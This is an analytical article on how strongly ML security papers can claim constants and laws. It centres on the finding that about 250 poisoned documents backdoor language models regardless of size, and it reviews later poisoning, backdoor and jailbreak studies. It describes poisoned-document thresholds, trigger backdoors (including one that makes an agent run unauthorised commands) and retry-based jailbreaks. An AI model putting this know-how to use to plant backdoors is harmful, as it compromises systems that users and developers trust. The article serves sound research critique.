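# Evidence standards for claims of universal constants and laws in machine learning security research

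## What is claimed when a security paper announces a constant, a law or a bound

Machine learning security is the study of how people attack systems that learn from data and how to defend those systems. Most papers in the field report experiments in which researchers attack a model, a trained system such as an image classifier or the language model behind a chatbot. Some papers also state a general rule, such as a number of malicious documents that suffices against a model of any size, a formula for how attack success grows with computing power, or a limit that no attack can exceed. A rule is more useful than a single result but easier to get wrong, because it covers many cases that nobody has tried. How much evidence it needs depends on exactly what the paper claims.

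### Attacks, threat models and success rates

Four kinds of attack recur in this literature. Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to make the model misbehave, for example by posting false web pages where a developer will collect them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and poisoning is one way to plant it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes, for example, an image model that outputs the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture contains a square of white pixels. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as an altered stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a harmful request presented as fiction.

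A threat model describes what the attacker knows, controls and wants. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes to an image of up to 1.5 on one standard measure of distance. An attack within this limit breaks the defence. If an attack exceeds this limit but is small on some other measure, it may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

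The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, prompts or inputs on which an attack achieves its stated goal. If 30 of 50 harmful requests get a harmful answer, the ASR is 60%. The rate depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three language models and scored the results in several ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 final answers had only translated the request back into English. The ASR also depends on the number of tries. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰,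 or about 60%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability of success over a whole population of attacks, which the threat model has to specify. Suppose method T succeeded on 65% of attempts in an experiment and method C on 40%. Concluding that T is better extends the claim to attacks that nobody made, and assumes that this success rate is the right measure of "better".

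### Five kinds of claim

In a hypothetical experiment, 50 bad samples broke model M, meaning that after training on them the model had a backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. The recipe for making bad samples is fixed, and N is the smallest number of them that breaks a model in a given setting. A paper could present this finding as any of five different claims, listed here roughly in order of the evidence they need.

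| Kind of claim | The finding, restated | Quantifiers spelled out | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 50 bad samples broke model M. | There is a model, a training set and a set of 50 bad samples such that the backdoor works. | One sound experiment |
| Invariance | The number of bad samples needed does not depend on model size. | For every two models in class C that differ only in size, N is the same within a stated tolerance. | Experiments that vary size widely and hold the rest fixed |
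| Universal constant | It takes 50 bad samples to break a model. | There is one number, 50, such that for every model, data set and trigger in class C, N equals that number. | Experiments that vary every factor the class leaves open |
| Scaling law | The number needed starts at 50 for model M and grows as the 0.1 power of model size. | There is a formula such that for every size in a stated range, including sizes outside the fitted data, it gives N within a stated error. | Correct predictions at sizes left out of the fit |
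| General bound | Nobody can break a model in class C with fewer than 50 bad samples. | For every model in class C and every set of fewer than 50 bad samples, by any recipe, the backdoor fails. | A proof, and evidence that real systems meet its assumptions |

The experiment on model M shows only that N is at most 50 for that model, which is less than its wording suggests. Using 20 samples might have worked as well.

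An invariance claim requires N to stay the same across model sizes, but it doesn't specify the value of N. A subtler trigger might need 400 samples at every model size, which would be consistent with invariance but would contradict a universal constant, since that claim fixes the value across triggers too. Failing to find a difference between model sizes is weak evidence that there is none. With a few noisy runs at each size, N could double without anyone noticing, so an invariance claim needs a tolerance and enough runs to detect a change larger than that.

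The order of the quantifiers matters as much as the choice of them. An English sentence such as "some number of bad samples will break any model" can have two meanings. It can mean that for every model there is some number of bad samples that breaks it, which is a nearly empty claim, since the number may differ for each model and may amount to most of the training data. It can also mean that the same number of bad samples breaks every model, which is a remarkable claim.

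The same data often fit both a scaling law and a claim of invariance. Under the invented law, model M needs 50 bad samples, a model ten times its size needs about 63, and a model a thousand times its size needs about 100. A researcher who tested only the tenfold range would see 50 and 63, and with ordinary noise could fairly report a constant. The predictions of the two claims differ clearly only at larger sizes, which this researcher did not test.

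A general bound is the only one of the five that experiments cannot establish, because nobody can run every attack. It needs a proof. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) describes the guarantee a proof gives as universal only within a model of the system, and only if the stated assumptions hold. Herley and van Oorschot insist in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that whether a real system meets those assumptions must be determined by observation. According to NIST, widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers rely on.

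The ordering is only approximate, because the evidence a claim needs also depends heavily on its scope, meaning the models, data sets, attacks and period of time it is meant to cover. A scaling law for one attack on one family of models may need less evidence than a constant for all models and all data sets. In the table, "class C" covers most of the scope, and that class is hard to define for language models. An image attack can be limited in how much it changes each pixel, but, as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out, researchers who study language models almost always let the attacker type anything. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that all security claims have a lifetime. The claim that a defence withstands every known poisoning attack could become false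 next month if a new attack is found, whereas it will always be true that 50 samples broke model M.

### How a claim grows in the writing

Small edits move a sentence from one row of the table to another without any new experiment. "50 bad samples broke model M" reports an event. Changing "broke" to "break" turns it into a prediction that the next training run will go the same way. Replacing "model M" with "language models" extends the claim to a class. Adding "whatever their size" makes it a claim of invariance, and writing "it takes 50" adds the claim that 49 would fail.

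Authors make such edits often. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of papers that evaluate AI systems, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts generalise from a particular model to AI as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In an uncorrected analysis of 18,565 abstracts, later abstracts were more likely to make such a claim. The audit covers AI evaluation in general, so the rate among security papers could differ.

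A much smaller check gave a similar result. *ScientistCrew*, a 2026 paper on a group of AI agents that writes research papers, includes a hand audit of finished AI-written papers. In two of them, the checkers found no errors in 260 entries for numbers and three errors in 86 entries for claims. The typical surviving error was a claim about a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested. Two papers are too few to establish a rate, but they show why checking a paper's figures is a poor way to catch overly broad claims, since the figures can all be correct even when the claim is too broad.

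### Why attack papers and defence papers carry different burdens

An attack paper usually makes an existence claim, so one successful attack is enough to prove that the system can be broken. A defence paper makes a universal claim, which one counterexample refutes. Its authors have to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds, including adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of goal a negative goal.

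Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe a system failing but cannot observe that it is secure, because security includes the future and a system with no known weakness may have one that nobody has found. He concludes that evidence can refute the claim that a defence is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that it is necessary. For example, disproving "a model is unsafe unless its developer filters the training data" would require a model that is safe without filtering, and nobody can observe that a model is safe. Herley worries that defensive measures accumulate, since new evidence can support adding a measure but never removing one.

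Attack authors lose their advantage once they generalise. "This recipe, with 50 bad samples, breaks every model in class C" is a universal claim, and one model in the class that survives refutes it because the claim specifies the recipe. If the claim were only that some set of 50 samples breaks every model, a survivor would prove little, since a better set might exist, and the claim would be very hard to test. "It takes 50", unless limited to a particular recipe, also implies that no attacker can succeed with 49. That is a security claim, which a cleverer attacker could refute at any time.

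Herley and van Oorschot complain that attack papers too often don't state which hypothesis the attack tests. Breaking a system that people believed secure corrects that belief, so it teaches much more than breaking one that everybody already thought weak, however high the attack success rate.

### Most cases and the worst case

The word "every" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a statistical universal, which holds for most members of a population, or a worst-case universal, which holds against the best attacker the threat model allows. "The filter stops poisoning with 50 samples" could mean that it stops 99% of sample sets drawn at random, or that it stops every possible set, including one an expert would build after studying the filter.

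Random testing supports the statistical reading. If a defence survives n independent random trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The same trials are almost no evidence about the worst case, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, notes a similar limitation in ordinary learning theory. The standard guarantee concerns average error, so a model can score very well and still be badly wrong on rare inputs, which an attacker can seek out.

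Retrying is the simplest way to exploit a low failure rate. In the main test of the study by Nguyen and colleagues, none of 50 plain harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2. When the researchers sent each request 100 times unchanged, the grading model counted at least one answer as a success for half of the requests.

Attacks give an upper bound on a system's worst-case robustness, and only theory can give a lower bound, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes problems where resisting most perturbations takes no more training data than ordinary learning, but resisting all of them can take arbitrarily more. For such problems, a statistical guarantee that covers most perturbations is a reasonable goal, provided the paper describes it as statistical.

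Even the word "universal" often has the weaker sense. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that the same small change, added to natural images, makes an image classifier mislabel most of them. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, a 2021 follow-up, acknowledges that there is no natural cutoff for the share of inputs a perturbation must affect to count as universal. Success on most images may be enough for an attacker but is much less useful to a defender.

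### Why people want general claims anyway

Suppose the developer of model M trained it on a million documents, so that 50 bad documents were 0.005% of the data, and now plans to train a larger model on a hundred times as many. The existence claim about model M does not establish whether an attacker would need the same percentage of bad documents to poison the new model, which would be 5,000, or only the same number, 50. The developer's budget for screening data depends on the answer, and so does a policymaker's judgement of whether larger models are harder or easier to poison.

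*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which implies that the practical risk shrinks as models grow. The result attracted interest because researchers outside the leading laboratories cannot afford to test this on the largest models and need a rule for extrapolating from smaller ones.

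Other researchers can check such a rule by reproduction, which means rerunning the original code on the original data, or by replication, which means testing the claim with new experiments. A successful reproduction confirms that the reported procedure gives the reported number. This is good support for an existence claim, but it adds no new model, data set or attack. Claims further down the table need replication in settings the original authors did not try, within the scope they stated. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data, citing the risk of misuse, so outsiders can check their result only by replication. Rerunning the same prompts on a commercial model may not reproduce the original experiment, because, as Rando and colleagues warn, companies update these systems silently and the prompts may reach a different model a month later.

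## Whether a fixed number of documents poisons a model of any size

Souly and colleagues claim that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays the same as models and their training sets grow, so the poisoned share of the data doesn't matter. They put that number at about 250. Their experiments support the claim that the number stays constant fairly well, over the sizes tested and to within a factor of about 2.5. The experiments give almost no support for applying the figure of 250 to other attacks, and some of them needed very different numbers.

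### The main experiment

The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million (600M), 2 billion (2B), 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal", after a study of how to split a computing budget between model size and data. The 600M model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the 13B model on 260 billion, 21.7 times as many. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, giving 24 configurations. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

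The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this backdoor in a freshly trained model, whereas many others show up only after further training. The team measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher for less predictable text, with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. They counted an average increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The main experiment therefore measured how garbled the output became, not an attack success rate (ASR).

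The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250, though not equally well. Curves in the announcement by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, show a final rise of about 240 for the 600M model and roughly 400 to 500 for the three larger models. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600M model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13B model's.

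These results rule out the older assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data. The 600M model needed more than 100 documents. If the requirement grew in proportion to the data, the 13B model would have needed more than 2,100, but 250 were enough.

The design's one weakness is that model size and data grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues note, while extra clean data might dilute the poison. These effects could cancel at 20 tokens per parameter but not at other ratios. The runs with half and double the data separate them, but only for the two smaller models and over a fourfold range of data. A 13B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would get about 1,150 tokens per parameter, far above any ratio in the experiment.

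### Other models, other backdoors, other numbers

The same paper reports experiments on existing models, which took less compute. The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate states, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Over 300 training steps, they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR followed the number of poisoned samples seen so far, almost regardless of the share. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. A model makes one adjustment per batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. If so, the number of samples is only a proxy for the number of those adjustments, though a good one when poisoned samples are thinly spread.

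A further test used versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training batches. Each was then trained on batches made up entirely of poison. All three reached a high attack success rate (ASR) after four of these batches, although the last version had already been trained on about four times as much clean data as the first.

They also tested fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the same behaviour and, in a separate attack, the switch to German. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to any of these attacks.

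| Experiment | Effect of the trigger | Range of clean data | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models trained from scratch | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
| Pythia 6.9B, batches of pure poison | Switch to German | 35,000 to 142,000 batches | About 4,100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | Compliance with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Roughly 30 to 34 for 80% ASR, by the authors' fitted equation |
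| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% ASR |

The third column supports the invariance claim, since the amount of clean data varied widely in most rows without changing the result much. The last column counts against any universal constant, because even within one row the number of poisoned samples needed depends on the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, while holding the model, data and backdoor fixed. The number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR of 80% ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

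The document is also a somewhat arbitrary unit. The poisoned documents in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. As Anthropic points out, an attacker who could get one web page into the training data could make that page longer.

### Why "no visible difference" is weak evidence

The main evidence for invariance is that the curves for different model sizes lie close together and the ranges of the three runs at each size overlap. Overlap is a poor measure of sameness because a noisier experiment would have produced wider ranges that overlapped more, and so would have looked like better evidence of a constant. With only three runs, there is also a one in four chance that all three fall on the same side of the true median and the range misses it.

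An equivalence test avoids this problem by starting from the assumption that the difference is larger than a margin chosen in advance. For example, the margin might be that the number of documents needed at 13B is within a factor of 1.5 of the number needed at 600M. The researcher may claim equivalence only if the data reject the starting assumption. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio usually has to lie entirely inside the margin, so an experiment too noisy to produce a narrow interval fails the test.

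Souly and colleagues set no margin for "near-constant", but their data would support a loose one. If the true threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents for both the smallest and largest models, the ratio of the two thresholds is between 0.4 and 2.5. Runs with 130, 160 and 200 documents on those models would narrow this range. More runs at 250 would not, because the team tried no number between 100 and 250.

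### How much growth the data leave room for

A factor of 2.5 sounds small, but it matters when someone extrapolates. Suppose the number of documents needed, N, grows as a power of the amount of training data, D:

N = c × D^g

Here c is a constant and g is the growth exponent. If g is 0, the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, and if g is 1, it is a fixed share of the data. In the fastest growth consistent with the main experiment, the threshold rises from just above 100 documents at 12 billion tokens to 250 at 260 billion, which makes g equal to ln 2.5 / ln 21.7, or about 0.30.

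A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 58 times the size of the 13B model's. With g = 0.30, the attacker would need 250 × 58^0.30, or about 840 documents. With g = 1, the attacker would need about 14,400. So the claim of a constant could be wrong by a factor of more than three, and developers still could not rely on the size of the training set for protection. Anyone who can write 250 documents can probably write 840, and these would make up only about one token in every 10 million.

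The runs on half the data lower the largest possible exponent slightly, to about 0.24. In these runs, the 600M model trained on only 6 billion tokens also failed to learn the backdoor from 100 documents and learned it from 250, which extends the range of training data to 43-fold. With an exponent of 0.24, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 670 documents.

In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, Anthropic's training curves show perplexity starting to rise about 75% of the way through training for the 600M model, 45% for the 2B model, and 55 to 60% for the two largest. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so by then the models had trained on roughly 190, 110, and 140 to 150 of them, respectively. The smallest model needed the most, the opposite of what we would expect if the number required grew with model size. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents,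 all four models began to change after about 100 to 125.

A sceptic could leave out the 600M model as too small to be typical. The starting point then rises from about 110 documents at 2B to between 140 and 150 at 13B, which gives an exponent of 0.11 to 0.15. Even an exponent of 0.15 gives fewer than 500 documents at 15 trillion tokens. The curves therefore make an exponent near 0.30 unlikely, but they can't show that it is zero. Each curve is an average of three runs, and a model that starts to produce gibberish halfway through training has trained on only half of its clean data by then.

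### The fitted equations

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues fitted equations to three of their smaller experiments. They used symbolic regression, a method in which a program generates many candidate formulas, keeps those that fit well and recombines them. The program could use addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. From the formulas with a small enough average error, the authors chose the simplest that contained the ASR, the size of the data set (n) and the number of poisoned samples (β). For GPT-3.5 Turbo the result was:

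ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned samples needed for a given ASR grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log n, where n is the data-set size. As n goes from 1,000 to 100,000, its natural logarithm goes from 6.9 to 11.5, and the logarithm of that goes from 1.9 to 2.4. The paper's own description of its fine-tuning data is therefore consistent with "near-constant" but not with "constant".

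The printed equation doesn't match the results in the text. For an ASR of 80%, it gives 32, 35 and 37 poisoned samples for data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, while the text reports between 50 and 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since the equation gives 54, 59 and 63 if the coefficient printed as 0.9 was really 0.94. An equation this sensitive to rounding is only a summary of the data, and the printed version is unsuitable for forecasting.

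The reported range of 50 to 90 is also consistent with some growth. If the smallest data set needed 50 samples and the largest, 100 times its size, needed 90, the number needed would grow roughly as data set size to the power 0.13.

For Pythia, the fitted equation is ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β), which doesn't contain n, even though the selection rule required all three quantities. The paper concludes that success in pretraining shows no dependence on the size of the data set. The 300-step runs can't support that conclusion, because they all had the same length and so the size didn't vary. The equation reaches an ASR of 90% at β = 4, so β presumably counts batches of pure poison, as in the test at three points of Pythia's training. In that test, the amount of clean data varied about fourfold, across three values. Over that range, a log log dependence of the kind found in fine-tuning would change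 the requirement by less than a tenth of a batch, which is too little to detect. The Pythia fit is equally compatible with no dependence on n and with the slow growth in the other two experiments.

The paper says it studies "scaling trends instead of scaling laws", a fair choice because claiming a law requires much more evidence. It also warns that many functions look alike within the range studied, that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, and that the equation's form depends heavily on which operations the program may use.

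### Later tests of count against share

In the closest later test, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was different. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. The backdoor made an agent, a model that acts through software tools, issue an unauthorised command, and it counted as installed if the ASR was at least 90%. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. There was no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoned share.

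The benign data varied only fourfold, on a single model. That is enough to reject strict proportionality, which would have moved the threshold fourfold. An exponent of 0.2 is harder to rule out, because it would have moved the threshold by only about a third. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%, so three seeds per configuration, as in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, could easily misplace a threshold.

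The share of poisoned examples did matter in one way, because models tended to misbehave even without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. Of 36 backdoored models trained with at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned examples than benign ones.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen an attack. Their poison was 5,000 lists of numbers that a model, instructed to answer in German, wrote in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A model fine-tuned only on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that,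 without clean examples for contrast, nothing in the training data links the odd behaviour to the name rather than to the task. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all or none were.

In this case, the same poisoned examples had either no effect or a large one, depending on how much clean data surrounded them. This limits the claim that the poisoned share of the data is irrelevant. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so the result does not restore the fixed-percentage rule.

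At least one study, *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), states its threshold as a share of the training data. It reports that backdoors in two models of DNA sequences took hold once about 1% of the data was poisoned, with no visible effect below about 0.35%, and that this threshold holds across model sizes and amounts of data. Within each training run, the poisoned share and the poisoned count rose together. Only a comparison between the two models can separate their effects, and the models also differed in architecture and in how they split up the sequences. The study is therefore much weaker evidence against a constant count than the 72 models are for one.

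Whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters also depends on what the attacker wants. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison degrades a model's performance on ordinary text and found that the damage grows approximately as a power of the poisoned share. This doesn't conflict with a constant count for backdoors. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean data, so little clean text counteracts the poison, whereas poison meant to cause general damage has to outweigh the rest of the training data.

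### Later tests of model size

Two studies varied model size while holding the data fixed, which the main experiment did not do. Both found that larger models are easier to poison.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model without changing its original parameters. The clean data was fixed at 546 examples. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the backdoor needed 23 to 25 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. With a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, it reached 58% with 5 examples and saturated by 15. Other settings also changed the threshold. Twenty-five examples gave an ASR of 100% with the standard adapter, 53% with one of half the capacity, and 79% with a different trigger phrase.

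Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of which 0.1% were poisoned. Both the number and the share of poisoned tokens were therefore the same for every model. After the developer's usual further training, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 13%, 52% and 93% of test prompts respectively. For the largest model, the attack success rate remained above zero when the poison fell to 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the original study's 250 documents.

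These results fit an explanation in which two effects partly cancel in the original experiment, with larger models needing fewer poisoned documents and larger data sets perhaps needing more. If so, the required number stayed constant only because the models were trained at 20 tokens per parameter, and a small model trained on a very large data set might need noticeably more than 250 documents. An experiment that held the model fixed and varied the clean pretraining data by a factor of a hundred or more would settle this, but nobody has published one yet.

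Whether larger models are easier or harder to backdoor also depends on the kind of backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) installed several kinds in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern. Backdoors that suppress refusals worked well at 8 and 12 billion parameters and poorly at 4 billion and below. Backdoors that steer the sentiment of an answer worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

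The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on how difficult the trigger is to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested triggers that fire only when all of a set of strings appear in the input, and found that the number of samples needed grew with the number of strings. In another experiment, the trigger was a rule about one secret position in a sequence of numbers. With 100 poisoned triggers, four models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 53% to 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With 10,000, they reached 86% to 94%, which suggests that 250 documents would achieve very little for a rule like that.

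### A theory that predicts the opposite

A mechanism would make the invariance more credible at untested model sizes. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, say that their theory offers one. They analyse a single "quadratic neuron", about the simplest model that can learn features, and train it to separate two overlapping clouds of data points. The attacker takes a share π of one cloud, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α and gives them the wrong label. When π is small and α is large, the attack success rate depends only on the product πα⁴. For a linear model, which can't learn features, it depends on πα².

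If an attacker poisons k of n points, π is proportional to k/n. When k stays fixed and n grows, πα⁴ stays the same only if α grows as the fourth root of n. Over the 21.7-fold range of the main experiment, the trigger would have to become about 2.2 times as strong. But Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase at every size. With α fixed, the formula requires a fixed π, so the number of poisoned points would have to grow in proportion to the data, which their experiment ruled out.

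The derivation couldn't easily have produced a constant count, because it assumes unlimited data and so uses only shares, not numbers of samples. The paper's experiments don't test the point either, since they vary π within training sets of a fixed 10,000 points. The explanation could still work if larger models respond more strongly to the same trigger by just the right amount, but Seddik and Seddik don't derive this, and they leave training on finite samples to future work. They do show that when the poisoned share is small, a model that learns features needs a much weaker trigger than a linear model does. That helps explain why a backdoor needs little poisoned data, but not why the amount needed doesn't grow with model size.

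### How the wording changed

The title of the original paper says that poisoning attacks on language models "require a near-constant number of poison samples". It doesn't specify a range of model sizes or a type of backdoor. "Require" also implies that fewer samples would fail, but the team showed this only for its own recipe at 100 documents. The abstract gives the range of model sizes, from 600M to 13B parameters, but also says "regardless of dataset size".

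Parts of Anthropic's announcement are more careful than the paper's title. Its central sentence begins "in our experimental setup with simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and the announcement says that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. But the same page states flatly that "model size does not matter for poisoning success". Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two of the paper's authors, left out the qualification about the setup in a short summary on the website of the Oxford research group involved. They wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume".

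Press reports mostly kept the general wording. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts "regardless of model size" in its opening sentence and the tested range in the next. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reports that this amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*, described 250 bad documents as enough to create a backdoor in "large language models". A 2026 review, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, presents it as a general fact that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents, though it gives the tested sizes with the 250 figure.

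In terms of the five kinds of claim, these writers turned an invariance observed over a 21.7-fold range into one without limits and, in the loosest versions, into a universal constant. The broader wording was already in the paper's title and abstract.

Souly and colleagues themselves stated the qualifications that were later dropped. They say that they explored only a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviour may need more data. Pallakonda and colleagues have since found a backdoor that does. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Their small test suggested that it might not. When they trained poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the backdoor, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples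 brought it below 30%.

Later evidence on this point is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that post-training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor in their 4-billion-parameter model, whose ASR was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. But they used about 100 million tokens of poison, more than 200 times the amount in 250 documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a milder kind of poisoning, which shifts a model's preference between two named entities and needs no trigger. Larger models were no harder to poison in that study, but instruction tuning left less than 15% of the effect in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, compared with about 40% in a model with 65 million.

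## What a fitted curve must show to count as a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts one quantity from another outside the range of the data used to fit it. A close fit inside that range only summarises the data, because some curve will pass close to any set of measurements. Souly and colleagues avoided calling their poisoning equations laws.

### Four formulas for the same measurements

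Suppose a developer trains a classifier to resist attacks. When the training uses 1, 2 and 4 units of computing power (x), the attack success rate (ASR, y) is 40%, 32% and 26%. Four kinds of formula are common in this literature, and all of them fit these results.

A power law, y = a x^b, multiplies y by the same factor whenever x grows tenfold, so it is a straight line of slope b when both axes are logarithmic. Adding a floor, y = E + a x^b, makes the curve level off at E when b is negative. A saturating exponential, y = E + A e^(−kx), also levels off, but much more abruptly. For a quantity that rises, such as attack success as the attacker's effort increases, the usual version is y = C(1 − e^(−kx)), where C is a ceiling. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%.

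| Formula | Fitted version | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = 0.40 x^(−0.322) | 40.0% | 32.0% | 25.6% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| Power law with a floor | y = 0.15 + 0.25 x^(−0.619) | 40.0% | 31.3% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Saturating exponential | y = 0.232 + 0.321 e^(−0.645x) | 40.0% | 32.0% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Sigmoid | y = 1 / (1 + 1.5 x^0.477) | 40.0% | 32.4% | 25.6% | 6.9% | 2.4% |

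Inside the measured range, the four curves never differ by more than 1.1 percentage points. An ASR of 32% measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the developer cannot choose between the curves. At x = 1,000 their predictions range from 2.4%, which would mean the developer has nearly solved the problem, to 23.2%, which would mean almost all the extra computing power was wasted.

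### Range and rival formulas

A power law describes what each tenfold increase in x does. Measurements from x = 1 to x = 4 cover 0.6 of a power of ten, so the developer has not observed even one full tenfold increase. A fourth measurement at x = 100 would help a lot. If the power law is right, the ASR there would be about 9%, with a standard error of 1.3 points on 500 prompts. That result would rule out both formulas that level off, but it might not rule out the sigmoid, which predicts 6.9%.

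The sigmoid is hard to rule out for a mathematical reason, which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, work through for attack success. They write the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), as a power of the attacker's computing power κ:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a

When ρ is small, 1 − ρ is close to 1, so ρ is approximately 10^b × κ^a, a power law with exponent a. When ρ is close to 1, the failure rate 1 − ρ follows a power law with exponent −a. A sigmoid of this kind is a power law at each end with a bend in the middle. A researcher who measures only one end will find a power law that fits well there but breaks down once success becomes common. Any rising power law for a success rate must eventually break down, because it would otherwise pass 100%.

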